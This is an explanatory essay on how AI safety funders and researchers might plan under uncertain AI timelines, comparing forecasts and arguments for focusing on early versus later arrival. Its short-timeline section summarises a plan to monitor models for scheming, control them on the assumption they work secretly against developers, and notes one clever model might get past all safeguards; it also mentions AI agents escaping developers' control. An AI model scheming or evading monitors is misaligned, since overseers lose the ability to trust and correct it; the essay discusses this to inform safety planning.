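# Planning for AI safety when the pace of AI progress is uncertain

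## What is uncertain, and what a safety plan has to decide

AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. It includes technical research on making systems do what their developers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, security against theft, and the laws and agreements that govern development. Much of this work concerns systems that do not exist yet. Nobody knows when they will exist, but the people who fund, staff and regulate the field have to choose now what to prepare for and by when.

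A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. In a "short" timeline, most of the probability falls within the next few years.

As of December 2026, AI models can carry out long software tasks on their own, and the length of those tasks is growing fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In May 2026 a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached an 80% time horizon of just over three hours, up from April's record of 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR's original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, according to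 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models' judgement lags behind these abilities, and when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

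AI also speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

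### Date, takeoff, route and effect

People who argue about timelines often have different events in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six: AI with some particular ability, an impact on the physical world, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, AI running AI research without human involvement, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction. The point of no return is probably the deadline that matters for a planner, and it could come well before any visible takeover.

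Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, may last months or many years. Its speed is a separate question from when it starts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains the difference with a feedback loop in which more capable AI adds to total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. This loop may or may not be strong enough to keep accelerating if the supply of computing power stays fixed. After the METR assessment, Davidson moved strongly towards an earlier date for full automation of AI research, but only moderately towards runaway acceleration, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, describes another doubt, common among people with long timelines: an AI that excels at AI research may still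 have to gather data from other fields before it can outdo experts there. If so, safety researchers might have years to study systems close to human level, rather than the months they might have in a fast takeoff.

It is also uncertain which technology will lead to advanced AI and who will be ahead when it arrives. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028 the US president, the main companies and the main technologies would probably be the ones we know. By 2035 a bubble might have burst and bankrupted today's leaders, China might have built its own chip industry in response to export controls, and the core technology might have changed. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. The lead can change much faster than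 that. Tadepalli had discounted Google DeepMind and thought the race was between OpenAI and Anthropic, until new Gemini models closed much of the public gap in about six months. A plan that relies on the goodwill of two particular companies, or on tools that fit one kind of neural network, could fail if the leaders or the technology change, whenever advanced AI arrives.

The last uncertainty is AI's effect on the world, which may not keep pace with its capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). It asked where AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (alongside electricity), 24% to level 9 (alongside agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (alongside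 the rise of humans).

### Why the definitions matter

Most dated forecasts concern one of a handful of milestones, and some of these are much harder to reach than others.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions, and LEAP uses a strict one. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

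Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation. Ord's working definition is AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. Ord picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and those that mature afterwards face heavy disruption.

The automated coder is a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says it is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group also forecasts two later stages. One is the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The other is the top-expert-dominating AI, which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive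 tasks.

So one person can expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI as LEAP defines it in 2045 without contradiction. No milestone has an exact threshold, either. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can plan for from the valley even though they couldn't say which step took them into it.

### Why one year is a poor summary

Suppose a forecaster lists ten equally likely outcomes for the arrival of some milestone: 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2037, 2042, 2055 and 2090. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. The median, with half the outcomes on either side, is 2033. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth, so it runs from 2029 to 2055. The average is about 2041, later than the median because the 2090 outcome pulls it up. The distribution is skewed because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could take a very long time.

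"2029" would be a bad summary of this forecast, since there is a 70% chance that the milestone comes later. "2033" is better, but it doesn't show that the forecaster takes both 2029 and 2055 seriously.

Real forecasts look much the same. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is among the best-known advocates of short timelines. His distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which Ord reproduces, peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also splits it by US presidential term, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later terms. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

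Readers mistake a forecaster's most likely year for a prediction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Seven months after publication, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Ord worries that when a named year passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss everyone who mentioned it.

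### The present spread

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that automated coders would arrive in 2028 or 2030. By November, after the METR assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Forecasts from the site Metaculus, reported in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, fall between this group's and those of the LEAP experts.

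| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, strict definition | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Ord (Forethought) | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | 2026 |
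| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | AGI, on four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | February 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (AI Futures Project) | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

Some of these numbers depend on conditions. LEAP's 2050 applies only if AGI comes this century. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so AGI becomes more likely than not after that, sometime before 2065. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that nobody deliberately slows it down.

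The LEAP experts also put more weight on early change than "2050" suggests. Their medians imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, but on average they give a 35% chance that AI will rank with agriculture or higher in impact by 2040. Means and medians aren't exactly comparable, but a fair number of these experts seem to expect enormous effects before AI meets the panel's definition of AGI.

Differing definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts, because people with the same milestone in mind still disagree. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and Tadepalli thinks top-expert-dominating AI is unlikely by the end of that year. Even a single model can give very different dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting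 model because changing one of its 33 parameters could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, which forecasters dispute. Every model also leaves things out. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, lowered its model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown factors.

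Planners call uncertainty "deep" when the parties cannot agree on how to model the future or on which probabilities to use in the model. AI timelines fit that description well.

### What hangs on the answer

The spread in forecasts matters more because safety work takes time to pay off, and some of it will take too long if people wait for the date to become clear and the short forecasts turn out to be right.

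- Research agendas: a test or monitor for existing models can be useful within months, whereas foundational research needs years. Ord recalls Allan Dafoe trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago; it now has hundreds of practitioners.
- Hiring and training: an experienced engineer can contribute in the first year. A doctoral student needs about five, and a school pupil more like ten.
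- Grants: the money works as slowly as whatever it buys. Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and it took 17 years to pass 10,000 members.
- Laws: the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties applying later still.
- Treaties: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took years to negotiate, opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970.
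- Careers: someone already working at a leading AI company can act tomorrow. Climbing the ranks of a government department takes many years, and even a book needs about five, by Ord's estimate, from first plan to real influence.

A safety plan has to decide how much effort to devote to each possible date. Probability alone cannot settle this, because the same work may do far more good in one scenario than in another. A scenario's leverage is how much good a given effort does if that scenario comes about, regardless of how likely it is. MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, argue that a plan has to consider both. The priority of a scenario is its probability multiplied by its leverage.

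Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance that AI will arrive in the current presidential term. If effort has the same leverage in every scenario, that term should get 28% of the weight in planning. If effort does three times as much good when AI arrives this term, probability times leverage is 0.84 for this term and 0.72 for all later dates together, so this term's weight rises to 54%. If effort does only half as much good, the weight falls to 16%. These multipliers are invented, but they show that two people with identical timelines can reasonably want very different plans.

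Leverage also varies with the kind of work and with who does it. MacAskill and Taylor write that outreach to school and college students, for example, seems much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that staff at frontier AI developers should focus more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is.

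There are five main views on what to do.

- Concentrate on early arrival: aim most effort at the next few years, when the world would be least prepared.
- Spread effort across dates: keep a mixed portfolio that includes slow work with large rewards if there turns out to be time.
- Choose robust measures: prefer steps that do acceptably well across many possible futures, even if they are best in none.
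- Commit now to act at thresholds: promise in advance to take stated measures once AI shows stated capabilities, whenever that happens.
- Slow development first: buy time for all the other work, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

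## Concentrating effort on early arrival

Some people would plan mainly for a world in which AI automates its own research within a few years, whether or not they think this is the most likely outcome. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the case in a comment on Ord's essay. Greenblatt agreed that forecasts should span a wide range of dates, but argued that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should still focus on short timelines. At the time, Greenblatt gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Since that leaves a 50% chance of it taking longer, the argument depends on effort making more difference if AI comes early.

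### Why early worlds might deserve extra effort

If AI arrives soon, few people will have prepared for it. The blogger tlevin argues in *Timelines to what?* (2026) that with more time, many more people, including world leaders, will probably turn to the problem, and existing work will have longer to pay off. One extra person therefore contributes more by preparing for early arrival than for late arrival.

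Greenblatt also thinks that worlds where AI arrives early are riskier, and that most safety work does more good where the risk is higher. Delaney argues that people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall probably expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, before anyone is ready. Half of the catastrophes they imagine might happen in the earliest fifth of their timelines, so someone trying to prevent catastrophe should focus there. This argument is strongest if early worlds are dangerous but not hopeless. Someone who thinks early arrival almost certainly ends in disaster should work on later dates instead, because only those worlds could still be saved.

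The near future will probably resemble the present, so planners can also tailor their work to it. A researcher can test a monitor today on models similar to those it will be used on, whereas someone preparing for 2040 has to guess what those models will be like. Greenblatt adds that people may think more clearly about concrete, near-term problems.

Finally, if AI progress turns out to be slow, there will be time to change course. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful later, and work aimed at late dates to be less useful if AI arrives early. Better security at an AI company would still help in 2035, but a training programme that produces its first experts in 2035 would not help in 2028. Delaney accepts this argument except for work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end.

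In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor object that the arguments from neglect and risk leave out considerations on the other side. Greenblatt names one, which is that the work of people who care mostly about making a good future better, rather than avoiding catastrophe, may have more leverage if AI comes late. Greenblatt doesn't currently agree with this, but is very unsure.

An example from tlevin shows how much the choice between training and working now can depend on leverage. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. The degree's value depends on when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be well after AI reaches a given capability. Greenblatt told tlevin that only about 15% of the importance falls before 2029, and on that basis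 the degree is clearly worth it. It is no longer worth it if work has three times as much leverage in the worlds before 2029, a multiplier that tlevin says could be totally wrong.

### What the plan contains

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn tried to work out what people should do if AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He imagines a company that will carry out any safety plan that delays development by no more than three months. He assumes no breakthroughs in safety research, no major treaties, no change in the basic technology and no company willing to stop racing.

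Hobbhahn expects catastrophe unless the company achieves two things. It must secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. It must also ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The company could then use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and apply the results to the next system.

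Most of the technical work uses improved versions of existing methods:

- Readable reasoning: many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers should try to keep this reasoning readable and honest, even if it doubles the cost of ordinary uses or multiplies the cost of high-stakes uses by five.
- Monitoring: smaller models, and cheap detectors that read a model's internal activity, look for signs of scheming or attempts to gain power. Hobbhahn wants a full team working on this at every leading company.
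- Control: developers assume that the model is scheming and look for ways to get useful work out of it safely. This becomes the main defence if its reasoning is no longer readable.
- Research on scheming: one project would search 100 million real model responses to see how often anything like it occurs.
- Evaluations: these test what models can do, and whether the monitoring and control would catch the cases that matter.

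Research that is more basic gets lower priority because it may not produce useful results in time. Hobbhahn suggests that some researchers might do better to write a hundred project proposals for future AIs to carry out.

Hobbhahn acknowledges the plan's weaknesses and compares it to fitting brakes to a car without thinking about airbags or seatbelts. The plan combines safeguards without good evidence that they fail in different ways, so one clever model might get past all of them. It is also inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay several times as much for readable reasoning.

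The security goal is hard to meet by an early date. Hobbhahn asks for at least level 4 on a five-level security scale. Asher Brass replied that the most capable state attackers could still steal the weights at level 4 if they made it a top priority. Level 5 is meant to stop them. But *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older analysis, put most companies at level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5 could take five years of research and development. Hobbhahn accepts that a company probably couldn't do everything level 5 requires in two or three years. It would have to choose the most important measures and start now on any that take years to build, even if it is planning for early arrival.

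Someone inside the company has to carry all this out. Hobbhahn would like a safety culture that perhaps only militaries have today, but doubts that companies can build one in time. Hobbhahn's fallback is for leaders to at least agree on what evidence would make them pause, and to actively look for it. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris plans for a worse case, in which only about ten people at the company work on the risk of misaligned AI, with a minimal budget. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially, especially if researchers outside the company produce work that the ten can use.

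Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disagrees with this reliance on insiders. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, grants that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that their safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflict with the company's main aim of releasing the next model. He also rejects each company's argument that it must get there first because only it would use the technology responsibly. Belief in early arrival can make that argument more tempting, a drawback that Greenblatt doesn't account for in the comment. The disagreement is partly about what insiders can achieve. Ten people might be able to install a good monitor without having any say over whether the company trains its next model.

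Hobbhahn's plan says little about governments, because it assumes that they won't react in time. In a reply to the plan, a commenter named Akash sketches what a version centred on governments would include:

- demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and rehearsed briefings for senior policymakers
- emergency preparations, so that governments notice urgent risks and respond to them
- an agreed answer to what trailing companies should do if one company pulls far ahead, such as merging with it to help
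- ready-made proposals for a national or international AI project, with ways to verify that everyone follows the rules

Akash admits that the US government may not intervene, but points out that governments can change quickly after a shock, as the US did when it passed the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. Events since then give Akash's argument some support. In autumn 2026 the UN Security Council met to discuss recent incidents in which developers had lost control of AI agents, and Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all spoke. Bengio still doesn't expect enough regulation in time, but proposals have a better chance if they are ready before such a meeting.

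### Choosing a target date

A plan like this needs a deadline, which seems to conflict with the advice to think in distributions. Siméon Campos, whose work on timelines and governance Delaney cites, argues that the advice suits large funders better than individuals. He thinks it is impractical for a person or small organisation to optimise over every possible date, so they should pick a year and aim to have solved their part of the problem by then. A large funder can cover the whole range. Although Campos has fairly short timelines, he would like funders to support AI safety work in China, which matters more if AI comes late.

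A target date settles practical questions. Suppose the field badly needs an organisation, and the only available founders are good but not ideal. Campos would probably fund them now if the target is before 2030, and wait a couple of years for better founders if it is later. An early target also favours reaching senior researchers over undergraduates, because senior researchers can contribute sooner.

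The danger is that people start to treat the target as a forecast. An early deadline makes risky projects look attractive, because there seems to be no time for anything safer. If AI takes fifteen years to arrive, a badly run organisation or a botched campaign could do damage for most of that time. Someone who picks 2029 as a target should still consider how a project would affect the world in 2040.

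The choice of year isn't obvious either. Delaney leans towards the year by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That is around 2028 or 2029 in Kokotajlo's distribution, and some time in the 2040s for the LEAP experts, who define AGI more strictly. So a rule that favours early dates produces a near deadline only for people who already expect AI fairly soon.

### The costs of being early

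People who stress early dates would suffer most of the loss of credibility that Ord fears when a named year passes. In his essay for Forethought, Ord imagines the result in 2035. Unemployment could be high and the public angry about AI, which might make strong regulation possible for the first time. But the people who had spent a decade working on the risks could have lost their influence because the disaster they warned of hadn't come.

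Readers argued about this in the comments on Ord's essay, with *AI 2027* as the example. One feared that after 2027 people would dismiss its authors as "tech-bro idiots" and miss the point of the scenario. One of those authors replied that naming a plausible year is fine if the writer is open about the odds. Another reader said it can be prudent to warn of a serious danger even if it is less than 50% likely to come so soon. That seems right, but being open about the odds may not be enough, since many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction anyway. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040, which will still be a credible statement if 2027 is uneventful.

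People can also prepare for an early date without predicting it. In November 2025 Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was unlikely to come true, but also described the progress people should expect to see beforehand if Anthropic was right, so that they could change their minds in time. Describing this progress protects credibility better than giving only a date, because readers can check the forecast before the date arrives.

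The worry about exhaustion rests more on common sense than on data. People can treat their work as an emergency for a year or two, but probably not for fifteen. The case for concentrating on early arrival assumes that people can change course later, but those who burn out in 2029 won't be there to do so if AI arrives in 2036. The usual answer is that a short deadline affects which projects people choose but need not affect their hours. Someone could do one-year projects at a steady pace for a decade. Morale can also suffer in other ways. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

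A focus on early dates could also leave too few resources for work that needs a decade. Ord thinks that the AI safety community already hedges strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. Another reader of the essay disagreed, arguing that much current research would be no use if AI came soon, and that too few people were trying to buy time. tlevin isn't sure that the field's present balance is far wrong. These are impressions, and Delaney suggests analysing how much effort goes towards each timeline.

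Even advocates of focusing on early arrival don't want to abandon work that takes a long time to pay off. Greenblatt has argued elsewhere that the field spends too little on building a community of people who care about the long-term future, and is also sympathetic, with less confidence, to doing more of this among undergraduates and high-school students. "Most people should focus on short timelines" still allows some people to do other work.

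## Spreading effort across near and distant dates

Greenblatt was replying to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026. Ord agrees that early arrival deserves extra effort, but he rejects the idea that someone has to win the debate between short and long timelines before anyone can plan. He thinks nearly everyone should hold a broad forecast, spread over decades, and then ask what mix of work suits it. He developed the argument further that August in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

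### Why the forecast should be wide

Experts have disagreed for years about when advanced AI will arrive. In early 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The people who disagree also have different knowledge. Economists, for instance, have studied earlier waves of automation. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that almost none of these other people see the matter more clearly. Ord finds that hard to justify, because when an expert disagrees with an equally good one, the other is right about half the time.

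The forecasters are also unsure of their own dates. Ord compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2023 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three distributions overlapped a lot and had the same long tail of late dates. Ord thinks mixing the three would be a reasonable approach for a planner. In a set of forecasts that Epoch AI collected the same year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Even Kokotajlo's interval, as Ord described it to 80,000 Hours, ran from nine months to 14 years, a nearly twentyfold range.

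Kokotajlo's earlier forecast by US presidential term shows the risk of planning for only one date. It gives a 35% chance that AI arrives in the most likely term, from January 2029 to January 2033. Suppose a planner prepares only for that term. If AI arrives earlier (28%), the planner's measures won't be ready. If it arrives later (37%), the planner will have turned down ten-year projects that might have finished in time.

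Waiting a term doesn't reduce the uncertainty about timing much. If January 2029 comes without such AI, and nothing else has changed the forecast, the next term's share of the probability rises from 35% to 49%. The term after that has 18%, and later dates still have 33%.

### Convenient dates and waiting for certainty

Ord worries that government ministers will hear "nobody knows" as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because some experts think it won't erupt for a decade. The experts' disagreement doesn't justify that. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, when there would be no time to build anything, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away.

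The other mistake is to wait until the date becomes clear. Ord thinks it probably won't become clear until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. Trends aren't enough to determine the date, even if they continue perfectly. METR's time horizon could keep doubling on schedule for years, but nobody knows what length of task corresponds to transformative AI.

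The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, narrow its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. But the uncertainty could grow if the evidence pointed to later dates, because the probability would then be spread over more years. This is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for a clearer date, because they are most likely to get one if the date is near, when they would have the least time to act on it.

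### Planning for 2035

If AI arrives in 2035, politics may have changed along with the leading companies and the technology. China might have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. The United States might no longer be a dependable ally of Europe. Ord also thinks that governments are more likely to be running the leading projects by then, because voters wouldn't leave the job to a company if they really believed it was about to build something more powerful than humanity. If unemployment were high, politicians might see slower AI progress as a benefit in itself, whereas today they see it as a drawback of making AI safer.

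In the Forethought essay, Ord therefore advises people to be more open to proposals that would fail in today's politics, and less keen on plans that depend on the details of the current situation. He also advises them to be slower to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies or the government, and suggests they could spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead.

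The more the world changes, the harder it is to prepare for, which is one of Greenblatt's reasons for working on early dates. Ord has to answer that some work keeps its value in very different worlds. Most of the slow projects he recommends, such as founding research fields and training students, do seem to. A trained expert can adapt to a new kind of AI more easily than a monitor designed for one of today's models can be adapted.

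One of Ord's examples is Bengio's attempt to find fundamentally different ways of making AI safe, with stronger guarantees than current methods offer. Wiblin said in the 80,000 Hours interview that this work would probably feel a little irrelevant if AI began to improve itself successfully within a year. Ord considers the case where there is more time and governments eventually become willing to delay superintelligence. They would find a delay easier to accept if someone could show them a credible, safer way to get the benefits later, and that research has to start years beforehand.

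### What a slow project is worth

When Ord began writing *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, he wasn't sure he should, because AGI might come too soon for the book to matter. There was time, and he often meets people who say it inspired their work on these risks. Afterwards he assumed it was too late to write another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

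Ord allows five years for a book to pay off, which covers planning and writing it, about a year at the publisher, and another year or more for it to have enough influence to justify the effort. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of being too late.

The same calculation applies to any slow project. If AI has a probability *p* of arriving before the project pays off, and the project would then be worthless, its expected value is 1 − *p* times its value if it pays off in time. To beat a quick project, it must do more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as much good if it pays off in time.

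| Chance that AI arrives first | Value that remains | How much better than a quick project it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 20% | 5 times |

Ord thinks slow projects with ten times the impact of the quick alternatives are not that uncommon, especially for people considering a change of career. Such a project would still have eight times the impact after a 20% loss. One reason slow projects can have more impact is that organisations grow. Within about five years of Ord's first idea for Giving What We Can, dozens of people were working on it.

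Ord accepts that the present neglect of AI safety also favours quick work, sometimes more strongly than the risk of missing the deadline does. If, for illustration, neglect made quick work three times as valuable, the book would have to be 3.75 times as good as the quick work, rather than 1.25 times. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after these adjustments.

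Ord suspects people reject slow projects more often than that because they imagine how they would feel if the project failed. If transformative AI arrived while his next manuscript was at the printer, he would regret having written it. But he doesn't think fear of feeling like "a chump" should decide the matter, since the book could still have been the best choice given what he knew when he started.

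The calculation also leaves out leverage, which may be higher in scenarios where AI arrives early and the book comes too late. MacAskill and Taylor try to estimate how much higher.

### Who should work on which date

Ord recommends hedging, by which he means putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this, and told 80,000 Hours that their mistake is bigger than any made by his colleagues in AI safety. He suspects those colleagues focus too much on early dates and neglect slow work.

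Ord admits that he can't see the field's whole portfolio. His impression gets a little support from *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The essay quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks that much of the AI safety community is now preparing for an intelligence explosion within a few years. But that is also one observer's impression, and it describes what people expect rather than where the money and staff go.

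A portfolio can be balanced across near and distant dates even if each person works on only one part of it. In the town beside the volcano, some people can write the evacuation plan while others dig. Someone who split every week between the two might do both badly.

This is how Ord answers Greenblatt. He agreed with nearly all of Greenblatt's points when Wiblin read them out, and said Greenblatt was right to keep working on early dates. But he doesn't think the points apply to everyone. Ord thinks someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 could reasonably pursue it, particularly if they have already spent a year working towards it. Someone who can improve a company's safeguards this year should probably do that instead.

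So Ord dislikes blanket advice, such as telling everyone to do only work that pays off within a year. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone go that far, and suggested that people who talk this way are exasperated by how little urgency they see elsewhere. Ord accepted that such advice might be useful if all it did was nudge a few people towards work that pays off sooner. But the speaker can't control who follows it, and a student with an unusual talent for building institutions may take it as seriously as the engineer it was meant for.

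If everyone specialises, though, somebody has to check that the combined effort is balanced across near and distant dates. Ord gives this job to funders, career advisers and people who build movements. He also suggests listing the things we would wish someone had started if we turned out to have ten or fifteen years. Wiblin proposed one candidate, a research institute on what society should do when there is no work left for humans. Establishing it alone might take three years.

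### Does the disagreement still justify so wide a forecast?

Many people have moved towards earlier dates since Ord's essay appeared. Within weeks, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. Ord had cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's broad forecast, with a median of 2032, for AI that learns on the job as well as a person. Patel changed his mind in about three months. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly by 2027. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel's interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development.

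Some of Ord's reasons for expecting later dates also became outdated quickly. When he recorded the interview in July, he described AI as only starting to prove non-trivial theorems. Patel's "avalanche" came within months. But Ord had allowed for this, saying that AI might master proof and still be unable to choose good questions or invent new fields, just as earlier systems mastered chess without understanding English. Nobody knows how many abilities like these AI has yet to gain.

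The experts don't agree either. Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together in late November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues against expecting rapid self-improvement. Forecasts also differ partly because of loose wording. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) contrasts the LEAP experts' median of 2050 with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it.

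Disagreement among forecasters should widen a forecast less when some of them are more reliable than others, and their records do differ. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had. This is a reason to give the slower forecasts less weight, though 18 months is a short test for forecasts that run for decades. Greenblatt said that considering other experts' views hadn't lengthened his timelines by much.

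In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised a different problem with Ord. Forecasters with short timelines have studied fast scenarios in detail, so the probability they give to late dates may mean little more than "or it takes much longer, and we don't know why". A late date could also mean that the technology was hard to build, or that a war or a treaty stopped it. Ord replied that planners should usually care about when the systems will exist, whatever the cause, since a researcher gets the extra years either way. That works for a researcher choosing a project, but less well for someone trying to negotiate the treaty, who can't count on extra years that depend on the negotiations succeeding.

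The case for a wide forecast holds up better than Ord's numbers. His 80% interval began three years away, which implies about a 10% chance of transformative AI by early 2029. Erdil, whom Ord used as his example of long timelines, now gives about a 20% chance of something similar by then. The milestones differ, and Ord's also requires the pace of science to have doubled, but his forecast now seems to give too little probability to early dates.

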